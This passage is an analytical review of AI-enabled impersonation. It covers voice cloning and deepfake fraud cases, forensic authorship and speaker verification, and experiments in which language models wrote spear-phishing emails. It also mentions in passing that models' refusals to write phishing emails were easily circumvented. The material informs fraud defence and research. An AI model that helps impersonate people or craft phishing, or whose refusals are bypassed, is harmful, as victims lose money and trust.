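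Messages between spouses may be easy to fake for a different reason, which is that many are very short. "Running late, start without me" contains almost no style to get wrong. A husband who receives it has no reason to doubt it, but he would probably find out within hours, when his wife came home on time. An impostor who wanted money from him would have to get it before then.

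## Cloned voices and faces: what listeners notice and what frauds have achieved

Ruth's husband would probably be slower to doubt her voice on the phone than a text message from her. Copying a voice is now one of the easier parts of impersonation, and criminals have used copied voices and faces to steal large sums.

### How a program copies a voice

A typical cloning system has two parts. An encoder turns a short recording into a list of a few hundred numbers, the speaker representation, which describes how the voice sounds. Its developers train it on recordings of many people, until recordings of one person give similar lists and recordings of different people give different ones. A speech generator then takes the list and a written text and produces audio of that text in that voice. If $a$ is the recording, $e(a)$ its speaker representation and $t$ the text, the generator draws new speech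 $y$ from

$$p(y \mid t, e(a)).$$

Neither part needs further training for a new speaker, so making a clone can take seconds.

The numbers contain nothing about Ruth's opinion of the supplier, and the generator would read any text in the same voice. Cloning a voice therefore takes no reasoning about the person, and a fraudster or a language model has to decide what she would say. The clone may also fail to capture how she would say it, because many systems sound like someone reading aloud and are weaker at strong emotion.

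The American Institute of Physics says a voice can be cloned from as little as ten seconds of recording, and some systems can work from three. ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here’s what to do* repeats the security company McAfee's claim that three seconds is enough for an 85% voice match, but a match score isn't the share of listeners who would believe the voice. Researchers have mostly used more, from a couple of sentences to about four minutes. Anyone who has spoken in a webinar has supplied that much, and for other people a voicemail greeting might be just long enough.

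If someone types a cloned voice's words in advance, the result is a recording, which can't answer questions. The robocall that imitated President Biden's voice in January 2024 worked this way. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that the call reached an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters and told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The man who made the call received $150 and used ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offers cloning from $5 a month.

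Live voice conversion replaces the fraudster's voice with Ruth's almost as soon as he speaks, keeping his timing and emotion. He can then answer the bookkeeper's questions, as long as he knows the answers. Live face-swapping similarly redraws his face on video with someone else's features as he moves.

### Listeners who don't know the speaker

Barrington and colleagues used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people from two short recordings of each person. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person, without mentioning AI. For the pairs from different people, they chose people with similar voices.

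In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners the same question about 100 American public figures, using a different commercial system, Cartesia Sonic 3. When a pair involved two different people, they shared a gender, a broad age group and a variety of American English. The table shows how often listeners in each study answered "same person". The figures from Barrington and colleagues are for the median listener, and those from Tang and Groh are averages over pairs.

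| What listeners heard | Barrington and colleagues | Tang and Groh |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

Listeners accepted voice clones about 83% as often as real recordings in one study and 86% as often in the other. Tang and Groh's clones look much less convincing than Barrington and colleagues' without this comparison, because Tang and Groh's listeners often failed to recognise two genuine clips of one person. That was probably because the clips came from different interviews and podcasts, whereas Barrington and colleagues' volunteers had recorded all their clips for the same project. The best text imitator that Shi and colleagues built managed about 62%, although its judges knew the person and could ask questions.

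Tang and Groh's listeners also mistook a different person for the same speaker about a quarter of the time. A woman of similar age and accent to Ruth might sometimes pass for her without any technology among people who hardly know Ruth's voice, and a clone would roughly double the woman's chances. The listeners had heard the real voice only seconds earlier, so a bookkeeper comparing a call with his memory of Ruth's voice might do worse, unless he talks to her often.

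The clones varied a lot in quality. For about a quarter of the pairs containing a clone of the same speaker, most listeners heard two different people. A fraudster can reduce this problem by listening to a clone before using it and making another if it is poor.

Some experiments ask instead whether a voice is human at all. Another 300 listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues correctly classified 67% of real clips and 61% of clones, where guessing would give 50%. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played 40 real voices and a clone of each to 50 British listeners, who had never heard any of the speakers. They called 62% of the real recordings human, and 58% of the clones. A standard measure of how well people can tell two things apart is

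$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of real recordings that listeners call human, $F$ is the share of clones that they call human, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A score of 0 means they can't tell the difference. Lavan and colleagues' listeners scored 0.10, while the averages from Barrington and colleagues imply a score of about 0.7.

At least two things could explain the gap between the studies. Lavan and colleagues cloned each voice from about four minutes of speech, far more than Barrington and colleagues used. They also removed breaths and background noise from every clip, and chose real recordings without obvious reading mistakes. This treated both kinds of voice equally, but it removed some of the evidence, normally present in a telephone call, that a real person was speaking.

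Lavan and colleagues also tested AI voices that didn't copy anybody. When these were mixed with real voices and clones, listeners called 72% of the real voices human, 70% of the clones and only 39% of the invented voices. In text, a machine can seem human more easily than it can pass for a particular person, but with these voices, copying a particular person seems to have been the easier way to sound human. However, the clones and the invented voices came from different ElevenLabs tools.

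Other studies report broadly similar results, though they vary widely. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that human accuracy on cloned voices was between 60% and 80% in a large proportion of past experiments. It also cites a study in which training helped, but in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training made no difference to listeners' answers. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people heard 16 openings of scam calls and did worse than chance, but the AI voices were stock voices, not clones, and the sample is too small to be strong evidence.

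People may be growing more suspicious without getting any better at spotting fakes. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people on speech from 138 systems. Accuracy on fake speech was about the same as in a similar study from 2021, but accuracy on real speech had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. Holding steady on fakes is fairly impressive given how much they have improved, but listeners now reject more than a third of genuine recordings. Someone who wrongly doubted that many real calls would soon learn to ignore their suspicions.

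### Listeners who do

Experiments with ordinary recordings show that people match familiar voices much more accurately than unfamiliar ones. There is less evidence about how well people detect cloned voices.

In a widely quoted result from *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021), listeners caught a clone of a professor's voice only 37% of the time. The 2026 paper on cognitive load appears to cite this as a result about people who knew him, but about two thirds of the largest group didn't know him, so the result is not as bad for familiar listeners as it seems. Fourteen students who knew him in person seem to have done much better than the weakest groups, who caught the clone only 27% of the time. The students also worked in IT and may have tried harder, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference.

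*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* describes an experiment with pairs of friends. Forty-seven people rated real and cloned samples of their own voice and their friend's, and 47 strangers rated the same samples. The strangers tended to rate the clones as more trustworthy, competent and attractive than the recordings. The speakers and their friends rated the clones about the same as the recordings or lower. One possible reason is that cloning systems smooth out accents and habits of speech, which may appeal to strangers but not to friends who are used to hearing them.

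*Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 65 followers of an online content creator watched an animated character speak in a clone of that creator's voice. Many commented on the likeness, but they often also mentioned differences from the real voice. The clone didn't bring their ratings of the character's trustworthiness or competence closer to their ratings of the creator. The character's stiff face probably contributed, and nobody was pretending the character was the creator, so the result is weak evidence about how people would respond to a cloned voice on the telephone.

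CREST, a British security research centre, suggests from a preliminary result that familiarity with a voice may instead make clones harder to detect. Its *Synthetic celebs fabricated family protecting against a new breed of cybercrime* reports that 120 participants identified 63% of AI samples imitating Donald Trump and about 73% of those imitating Linus Sebastian, who has a smaller following. The comparison covers only two speakers, though, and the Trump clone may simply have been better.

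People who know a voice well probably notice more flaws in a clone, but they may not conclude that the caller is an impostor, because a bad line or a cold can make a real spouse sound odd. Criminals may even add background noise or make the call seem to cut out, according to an analyst quoted by ITPro. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a spouse or parent takes an unexpected live call from a clone, the situation that worries families most.

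Live video is harder to fake than a voice, at least when software runs the whole conversation. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), participants talked to an AI agent with a face and a voice, and were told only afterwards that it wasn't human. Some said they realised within 30 seconds, because of the voice, the body language or the strange office behind the agent. Another took up to a minute, and noticed that the agent kept echoing their phrasing. Some never realised. The agent wasn't imitating anyone they knew, and a human fraudster using a face swap wouldn't have the same trouble with conversation.

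### Frauds that worked

Fraud using cloned voices appears to be older than convincing chatbots. Khaleej Times' *Deepfake fraud* (2026) recounts a 2019 case in which criminals used an AI-generated voice to pose as the chief executive of a British energy company and got another executive to transfer $240,000. If the account is right, it strongly supports the claim that voice imitation arrives early, since no AI system of that time was close to general intelligence. People must have planned the fraud and chosen the words.

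The best-known case involves Arup, a British engineering firm. In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with what seemed to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fake. He then made 15 transfers worth about £20 million. Hong Kong police said at the time that the approach had begun with a message about a secret transaction. The message made him suspicious, but the call reassured him, and he discovered the fraud only when he later checked with head office. This is perhaps the clearest example of a convincing imitation overcoming doubts that might otherwise have led someone to check. It may also be true, as a security specialist quoted in *Khaleej Times* thinks, that timing and context mattered more than the quality of the fakes, and that the company's payment process was at fault for letting one conversation trigger the transfers.

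American prosecutors have described a similar method on a larger scale. According to Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud*, an indictment unsealed in November 2026 accuses three men and their associates of targeting thousands of businesses between July 2024 and February 2026. Prosecutors say the group looked for accounting staff who could approve large transfers and sent them a non-disclosure agreement in the chief executive's name. The group then phoned or video-called them using the executive's cloned voice and sometimes face. The fake executive referred them to someone posing as a lawyer at a real international firm, who told them where to send the money. No court has yet tested these allegations.

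The lawyer's role probably needed much less technology than the executive's. Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026) reports that one defendant usually played the lawyers himself, using a handwritten script that included lines to stop victims from discussing the calls with colleagues. An employee who had never met the lawyer had nothing to compare his voice with. The fake lawyer still appeared to confirm the story independently, and the secrecy kept the employee away from people who could have disproved it.

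The scheme seems to have failed much more often than it worked. Prosecutors list six thefts totalling about $32 million, or a little over $5 million each. If the rest of the alleged $129 million was taken in thefts of the same average size, there were roughly 24 in total. That is at most about 1% of the targets, assuming "thousands" means at least two or three thousand. The unlisted thefts may have been smaller and more numerous. In one failed attempt, an employee of a New York investment bank authorised a payment of about $2.85 million, but the back office stopped it.

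A larger loss came from a single victim. Biometric Update's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*, which relays a Reuters report, describes how Paolo Molesini, then chair of the private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message in the name of Carlo Messina, chief executive of the parent bank, and then a phone call in the cloned voice of a senior lawyer. Molesini told his finance department to arrange transfers, mainly to China and Hong Kong, and the bank lost €95 million, of which the authorities have recovered about €53 million. Someone had to check with Messina or the lawyer to catch the fraud, because Molesini had given the order himself and would have confirmed it if the finance department had called him back.

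These conversations could all have been fairly short, but in the Swiss canton of Schwyz, fraudsters phoned an entrepreneur over two weeks using what sounded like a business partner's voice. He sent several million francs to an account in Asia, and Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions* says that nobody discovered the fraud until after several transfers. This is evidence against the idea that an impersonator will be caught if the conversation goes on long enough. Its strength depends on how well the two men knew each other and whether they talked about anything except the deal, but the report doesn't explain either.

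### Frauds that failed, and two politicians

In 2024 someone impersonated Benedetto Vigna, Ferrari's chief executive, to try to get a payment for a supposed acquisition. Shkvarun (2025), in *Scammers Can Deepfake Your CEO in Just 3 Minutes for $15*, writes that the attempt failed when the recipient asked something only Vigna could answer. News reports at the time said the question was about a book he had recommended a few days before. No voice sample contains that information, however good the clone, and the same weakness gave away the text imitators when judges asked about recent events.

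LastPass, which makes password software, had a similar escape in 2024, when an employee reported calls, texts and a voicemail from someone posing as the chief executive. The employee could have found the approach suspicious even if the voice sounded right.

In June 2025 someone posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, contacted at least five people on Signal, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. A State Department cable said the impostor had used AI to imitate Rubio's writing and voice, and had left voicemails for at least two of them. An official called the attempts unsuccessful and not very sophisticated, but it isn't publicly known what gave them away. The purpose seems to have been to gain access to information or accounts, so there was no payment for finance staff to stop.

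In February 2025, callers posing as Guido Crosetto, the Italian defence minister, and apparently using a clone of his voice, asked some of Italy's richest business people for money to free kidnapped journalists. They promised that the Bank of Italy would repay it. Iran had released an Italian journalist only weeks earlier, which made the story more believable. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million, which police later traced to a Dutch account and froze. Other targets were suspicious, and Crosetto went public after he learned of the calls.

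None of these cases shows how much the imitation contributed. Fraudsters were posing as chief executives long before voice cloning, and here they also used authority, secrecy, urgency and a second contact. The people imitated were mostly executives, politicians and lawyers, whose voices a victim might recognize without knowing them well. The news also mainly covers enormous losses and embarrassing failures, and rarely the thousands of calls that ended when somebody hung up.

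### What the loss figures count

For 2024 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded about $2.8 billion in losses from business email compromise, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, recorded about $2.95 billion from impostor scams. The FTC's count of more than 845,000 impostor scams that year includes texts from fake banks and calls from fake tax officers, often with no AI and no imitation of any particular person. The count therefore does not support Shkvarun's use of it as evidence that seconds of audio can make a convincing clone.

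Fraud complaint categories record the story the criminal told or the channel he used, so an email from a hacked mailbox and a video call with a cloned executive can both be filed under business email compromise. Adding a question about AI to the complaint form would help only a little, because victims often can't tell a cloned voice from the real one or from a good human mimic.

Private surveys about deepfakes usually count attempts. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, cited by Help Net Security, 41% of corporate security chiefs had seen at least one deepfake incident on an employee's audio call in the past year, and 36% had seen one on a video call. These figures include calls that fooled nobody. The consultancy Deloitte projected that AI fraud could cost the United States $40 billion by 2027, according to Biometric Update, but this is not a count of losses.

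Even a large increase in voice cloning could be hard to see in the official totals. The $129 million in the American indictment covers 20 months and victims in several countries, yet it is less than 3% of what Americans would report losing to business email compromise in that time at the 2024 rate. By contrast, one theft as large as the one in the Fideuram case would have made Britain's 2025 losses to criminals posing as company bosses many times larger.

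## Written and spoken impersonation under forensic examination

Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie while they were on a cruise around the world, then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, which would reassure someone hoping to hear from her. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) recount that the linguists who examined the emails looked at where in the sentence the semicolons came and could tell that Debbie's did a different grammatical job from his.

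A forensic examiner is much harder to fool than the bookkeeper, because the examiner has time, software and usually plenty of the person's real writing.

### Distances and likelihood ratios

Authorship verification means deciding by measured features of style whether two texts have the same author. The examiner starts with texts that Ruth certainly wrote and compares a questioned text with them. Some methods count short sequences of letters, or small words such as "of" and "but", and often hide the nouns and verbs first so that the topic can't influence the result. Others use a neural network that does for writing what a cloning system's encoder does for voices, giving similar lists of numbers to texts by one person. If $u$ and $v$ are two such lists, a common measure of the distance between them is

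$$D(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 0 when the lists have the same proportions and grows as they diverge.

To interpret the distance between two texts, an examiner needs to know how far apart texts by the same person and texts by different people usually are. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Harshit Gupta and Shunichi Ishihara measured this on Amazon reviews of about 700 words each by 2,144 people. With the best of the six networks they tried, two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. The threshold that best separated the two groups was about 0.26, so they counted any pair closer than that as the work of one author. The groups overlap, so any threshold will misclassify some pairs.

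A threshold also treats a distance of 0.25 like one of 0.05. Forensic scientists therefore prefer a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence $E$ is under two explanations:

$$LR = \frac{p(E \mid \text{Ruth wrote it})}{p(E \mid \text{someone else wrote it})}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that both groups of distances follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.07, which roughly fits the separation that Gupta and Ishihara report. A distance of 0.20 then gives a ratio of about 20, meaning the evidence is twenty times as probable if Ruth wrote the text as if someone else did. At 0.30 the ratio is about 0.6, which is nearly useless, and at 0.38 it is about 1/30. The ratio alone does not give the probability that Ruth wrote the text, because a court has to multiply it by the odds from everything else it knows. If the other evidence makes the odds 50 to 1 against Ruth having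 written it, a ratio of 20 still leaves them at 2.5 to 1 against.

An imitation that fools the bookkeeper can still fail forensic examination. The bookkeeper only asks whether the message sounds like Ruth, so a fluent message that leaves out capitals the way she does passes. The examiner also asks whether it sounds more like Ruth than like other people. To pass that test, the message needs roughly the right mixture of many small habits that Ruth has never noticed and the bookkeeper couldn't list.

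### Six models and a hundred reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara tested six models that were available in January 2026, all of which now have successors. They chose 100 reviewers who wrote very consistently. For each request, they gave the model three reviews by one reviewer (about 2,100 words in total) and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. They used a simple prompt and a more detailed one that also forbade copying, and collected 400 reviews from each model.

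| Model | Distance, simple prompt | Distance, detailed prompt | Judged to be the same author | Sentences copied exactly (simple / detailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.31 | 0.30 | 32.5% | 743 / 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 2.5% | 11 / 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.5% | 38 / 2 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0% | 2 / 3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0% | 13 / 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0% | 34 / 47 |

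Except for Gemini's, the imitations were about as far from the person's own reviews as a stranger's reviews would be, or further. Gemini's 32.5% should be compared with a figure close to 100% for genuine reviews, because Gupta and Ishihara chose only people whose genuine reviews were all within the threshold of one another.

Gemini also did much of its impersonation by copying. The reviewers repeated 58 sentences exactly from one group of their reviews to the other, while Gemini copied about 700, even when the prompt told it not to. Sometimes it changed a word or two, as when it replaced "Fitbit" with "the developers" in one reviewer's remark that convincing Fitbit to implement something was the hard part. Most of the other models reused a reviewer's phrases less than the reviewer did.

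Gupta and Ishihara are right that copying isn't the same as learning a style, but a fraudster has no reason to care about the difference, because a sentence Ruth wrote sounds exactly like her. An examiner who has the messages the sentences were copied from could find them with a simple search, but one who has only her other messages might count the copied phrases as evidence that she wrote the text.

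The results also show a weakness in the ordinary likelihood ratio, which usually compares Ruth with a random other writer who isn't trying to sound like her. If the examiner suspects an imitator, the comparison should be with an imitator. For these hundred reviewers, a genuine text always passes the threshold and a Claude imitation passes 2.5% of the time, so a pass favours the real person over Claude by 40 to 1, but over Gemini by only about 3 to 1.

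Examiners can separately test whether a machine wrote the text. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier to identify which of the six models, or a human, had written each review. It was right about 87% of the time from word frequencies alone, and more than 95% of the time on the human reviews. It did worst on Gemini, whose reviews it most often mistook for human ones. Finding that a machine wrote the message is useful evidence if Ruth never uses AI, but if she has a chatbot tidy up her emails, as many people now do, it doesn't show that someone else sent it.

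The models were better at imitating reviewers whose own reviews were more alike (for Gemini, the correlation between a reviewer's inconsistency and the imitation's distance from their reviews was 0.66), but how unusual a reviewer's style was made no reliable difference. Part of the correlation may be arithmetic, since any text will tend to be further on average from three dissimilar reviews than from three similar ones. Still, Ruth's odd habits probably protect her from imitation less than inconsistency would.

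### How hard the attacker tries

Zeng and Nini got a similar result with GPT-4o, an older model, on writing closer to what a fraudster would produce. They gave it a person's emails, text messages or tweets and had it rewrite somebody else's text in that person's style. Across six verification methods, the great majority of the likelihood ratios favoured a different author from the person being imitated. This evidence was strongest for the tweets and weakest for the emails, and one of the six methods often gave nearly neutral ratios. More elaborate prompts didn't reliably improve the imitation.

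Two of the neural methods rejected the imitations more often than they rejected genuine texts by other people. Zeng and Nini think this is partly because GPT-4o's vocabulary was too varied, whereas people tend to reuse the same words and constructions. However, all the imitations within each genre were rewrites of a single source text, so an unrepresentative choice of text could have affected the results.

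Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Masks and Mimicry*. They took pairs of fan fiction texts that a verification program had correctly attributed to different authors, and rewrote one text in each pair to imitate the other's author. At best, 78% of the rewrites imitating one of the five target authors made the program attribute both texts to the same author. The same method succeeded only 11% of the time with another target author. A second method averaged between 50% and 55%, depending on the model.

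The attacker's effort probably explains part of the difference. Zeng and Nini considered an attacker with ordinary access to a chatbot, while Alperin and colleagues built systems to defeat verification. But Alperin's team also attacked a single neural program instead of six different methods, and used stories instead of messages. Their texts were about 250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), roughly half the length that Zeng and Nini used for tweets. Measuring the effect of effort would require running both kinds of attack against the same methods on the same texts.

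The models that Alperin and colleagues used were all small and free, and the 78% came from a method built on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT 5.2 Pro is far more capable, but it never passed in Gupta and Ishihara's test. The tests are too different to compare directly, but fooling verification software doesn't seem to depend mainly on general ability, which gives some support to premise 1 of the argument about timing.

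Text that fools the software may not fool a reader, though. One sample imitation in *Masks and Mimicry* says twice in one sentence that a character had been "expecting a little more". A verification program might accept that, but the bookkeeper would think something was wrong if Ruth repeated herself that way.

The obvious missing experiment is a test of verification against a current model fine-tuned on thousands of one person's messages, the approach that worked best on acquaintances in Shi and colleagues' experiment. Zeng and Nini left out fine-tuning because it needs more data and resources than a casual attacker has, and Gupta and Ishihara did so for much the same reason. Their results show that verification resists casual imitation, but not how well it would work against someone who had stolen Ruth's whole archive.

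### Everyday writers and the problem of content

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models could imitate 400 ordinary writers. They gave each model a summary of a real text and asked it to write the full text, with either five samples of the author's writing or none. Verification software then compared the result with the real text. The table shows how often the software attributed both to the same author, averaged over the four models tested both with and without samples.

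| Kind of writing | No samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 94% | 96% |
| Emails | 85% | 96% |
| Forum posts | 53% | 61% |
| Blogs | 9% | 19% |

The 96% for emails is weak evidence that the models copied people's style, because the software also accepted 85% of the emails by models that had seen nothing the person had written. It probably accepted those emails because they covered the same points as the real ones. Zeng and Nini used emails from the same collection, the archive of the collapsed energy company Enron, but they avoided most of this problem by starting from somebody else's text. They also hid the topic words from half of their methods.

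The difference between the two columns is a better guide to how much style the models picked up, and it is at most about 11 percentage points. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten had little effect.

A fraudster could benefit from the same confusion. If Ruth has been complaining about a supplier for years, a program that is sensitive to content might mistake someone else's email about that supplier's late deliveries for hers.

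Wang and colleagues also ran the texts through GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI writing. It classed most of them as machine-written, and even texts from the best combination of model and genre passed as human only 54% of the time.

The kind of writing affects accuracy even when software only has to tell a person from a machine. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, gave a program 500 words by a human and two continuations, one by the same human and one by a model. The program chose the continuation closer in style to the opening. It was right about 80% of the time overall, every time on transcripts of speech, and 55% of the time on academic prose, compared with 50% for guessing. Academic writing follows conventions that leave less room for personal habits, and formal business letters may be similar.

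### Voices

Automated speaker verification works in much the same way. It computes a representation of the speaker in a known recording and another from the questioned recording, then checks whether the distance between them falls below a threshold. Some banks have used it to identify customers by telephone.

Voice cloning is a problem for this method because cloning programs are designed to reproduce nearly the same features that the verification program measures. The features that make a good clone sound right may therefore also get it past verification. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox reported getting past his own bank's telephone voice check with a clone of his voice. With text, by contrast, a model's imitation can sound right to a reader and still get the measured habits wrong.

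Spoofing detection, unlike speaker verification, tests whether the sound came from a living speaker or a machine. A detector learns from many examples of real and synthetic speech to pick up traces that the synthesis leaves behind, some of them inaudible. An examiner needs both tests because spoofing detection could miss a human mimic whom speaker verification would catch, and speaker verification could accept a clone that spoofing detection would catch.

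The main weakness of spoofing detectors is that they learn the traces left by particular generators. A detector that is very accurate on the generators in its training data can do much worse on others, because they leave different traces. For this reason, ASVspoof, a series of research competitions that began in 2015, includes generators in its tests that are missing from the training data. Telephone lines and messaging apps make detection harder by compressing the sound, which can remove the traces or add similar ones. A published accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will identify a clone made with newer software.

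If cloned voices are rare, even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms when a bank ran it on every call. Suppose it is right 95% of the time on both real and cloned voices, and one call in a thousand uses a clone. In 100,000 calls it would catch 95 of the 100 clones and wrongly flag 4,995 genuine customers, so fewer than one alarm in fifty would be real. If a new voice generator then reduced the number of clones caught to 60, total alarms would fall only from 5,090 to 5,055, and the bank might not notice. A positive result is more reliable when an examiner tests a single disputed recording, because there is already some reason to suspect that recording.

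### One short message

The message asking the bookkeeper to pay before lunch is perhaps twenty tokens long. Zeng and Nini pooled tweets until they had 500 tokens of questioned text and 2,000 of known text, and Alperin and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the minimum for a useful test at around 250. Suppose 500 tokens of an imitation would give odds of 100 to 1 against Ruth, and that the evidence builds up evenly. Twenty tokens would then give

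$$100^{20/500} \approx 1.2,$$

or odds of 1.2 to 1, which nobody should act on.

Real disputes are also messier than most experiments, since the known texts might be long reports and the questioned one a chat message. According to *Keep It Private* (2024), a 2022 authorship verification competition showed that the task was still difficult when texts varied in kind and length. Many entries did worse than a simple comparison of letter sequences.

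The examiner usually can't help in time either, because the bookkeeper pays before lunch and nobody examines the message until somebody notices that the money has gone. A company could run verification software on incoming email, but the programs Wang and colleagues used misjudged about one pair of texts in ten, even when humans had written both. If a filter flagged a tenth of Ruth's genuine emails, the bookkeeper would soon ignore it.

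Forensic examination is more useful when the impersonation lasts a while or when the question is who was responsible. The killers of Danielle Jones in 2001 and Jenny Nicholl in 2005 texted the victims' families from the victims' phones, and linguists later analysed the messages. Starbuck's three years of emails gave linguists a large sample to analyse. A fraudster would leave a similar record after posing as Ruth for weeks, but almost nothing to measure after sending three lines and disappearing.

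## Automated spear-phishing compared with human experts

Researchers can measure whether a message works even when it is too short for forensic examination. They send harmless phishing emails to many people and count who clicks the link. Several teams have used this method to compare language models with skilled human phishers. Most of the emails didn't claim to come from anyone the recipient knew, so the results are much weaker evidence about impersonation than about phishing in general.

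### Which parts a machine has done

Someone running a spear-phishing campaign has to research each target, choose a sender and a pretext (the story that gives the target a reason to act), write the message, and answer any replies.

Programs can now do most of the research on a target. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues describe a program that searched the web for each participant and wrote a profile. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of participants and described the wrong person for 4%. Participants had already given their university and field, which made them easier to find. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues started with only email addresses and found public information about 4,010 of a German university's 7,741 employees.

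Choosing the sender and pretext is only partly automatic. In the study by Czybik and colleagues, a model picked the most suitable of twelve senders for each target and chose its own topic, often a conference invitation or a proposal to collaborate. But the researchers invented the senders and set up their web addresses. In both this study and the one by Heiding and colleagues, models wrote the emails, following instructions that people had prepared. Most models refused when Heiding and colleagues openly asked for a phishing email, but the refusals were easy to get around.

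In these experiments, the exchange ended when the recipient clicked or, at most, typed in a password. The studies don't show whether a model could answer as the person it was impersonating if the recipient wrote back, for example to ask which invoice the sender meant.

### A tie among 101 people

In a 2023 experiment with 112 participants, GPT-4 was well behind human experts at phishing. According to a summary by Czybik and colleagues, at most 44% of people clicked on GPT-4's emails, while up to 79% clicked on emails that humans wrote using psychological techniques.

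A year later the gap between automated and expert emails seemed to have closed. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, first reported an experiment in which 101 students and researchers each received one of four kinds of email. Ordinary scam emails drew clicks from 12% of recipients, emails by human experts from 54%, fully automated emails from 54%, and automated emails that a person had checked from 56%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote the automated emails. Human checking made little difference, perhaps because the emails needed few changes. The researchers edited the text of about half of those they checked, and three quarters of the edits were minor, such as changing a word or two.

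Equal percentages in groups of about 25 people don't establish equal skill. The 95% margin of error on the difference between two 54% rates is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.54 \times 0.46}{25}} \approx 0.28,$$

or 28 percentage points either way. The program could be much worse than the experts, or much better. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 760 people in each group. Its advantage over ordinary scam email is much safer, since even allowing for chance it was probably between 20 and 65 points.

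The comparison was also uneven because the experts sent one email, offering places on a research project, to their whole group, whereas the program wrote a different email for each person. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, several lines of text accidentally became one large link. Eight of the 11 people who received those emails clicked, compared with five of the other 13. The difference may be luck, since a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. But if the mistake did attract clicks, fewer than 54% of people would have clicked on the email the experts meant to send, and the program might have done better.

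Better models don't explain the whole change since 2023, because the experts' rate also fell, from as much as 79% to 54%. The two experiments used different people and emails. Heiding and colleagues also graded the emails themselves, and judged that 71% of those from 2024 needed no changes, up from 25% in 2023. But all their 2023 grades are multiples of 25%, so they may describe as few as four emails.

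The participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails in return for a $5 gift card or donation, which probably made them more likely to click than a busy bookkeeper. The automated emails came from invented senders and the expert email from a supposedly eminent researcher, so the experiment didn't test whether a model could pass for someone the recipient knew. Participants who explained their suspicions mentioned the sender most often.

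### A larger test, which the expert won

Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger experiment as part of their German university's phishing training. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote individual emails to 100 employees, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. The program generated emails for 3,310 others, and everyone else received one of two generic emails.

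| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by an expert | 99 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the AI's personalised emails, but that is a share of the emails sent, while the other figures are shares of those delivered.)

The expert's true rate is plausibly between 17% and 34%, and even 17% is well above the program's rate. This comparison was fairer than the one with 101 people because the expert tailored every email and used the same invented senders as the program. But the program was limited to small, free models that the researchers ran on their own hardware, the largest with 14 billion parameters. A frontier model would probably have done better, and ChatGPT wrote better profiles in a small trial. Neither team tested a current frontier model on people.

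The weakness of these models helps the argument about timing. Nobody would call them generally intelligent, yet they found the information, picked the sender and wrote emails that a tenth of recipients clicked on, a week or more after the university had warned everyone to expect a phishing exercise. That supports premise 1 for personalised phishing, but not for imitating Ruth, which the models never attempted.

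Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. This probably overstates the effect of personalisation, because everyone who got a personalised email had public information online and most of those who got a generic one did not. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, which allows a better comparison. The next table combines the two kinds of generic email.

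| Amount of public information | Clicked AI's personalised email | Clicked generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
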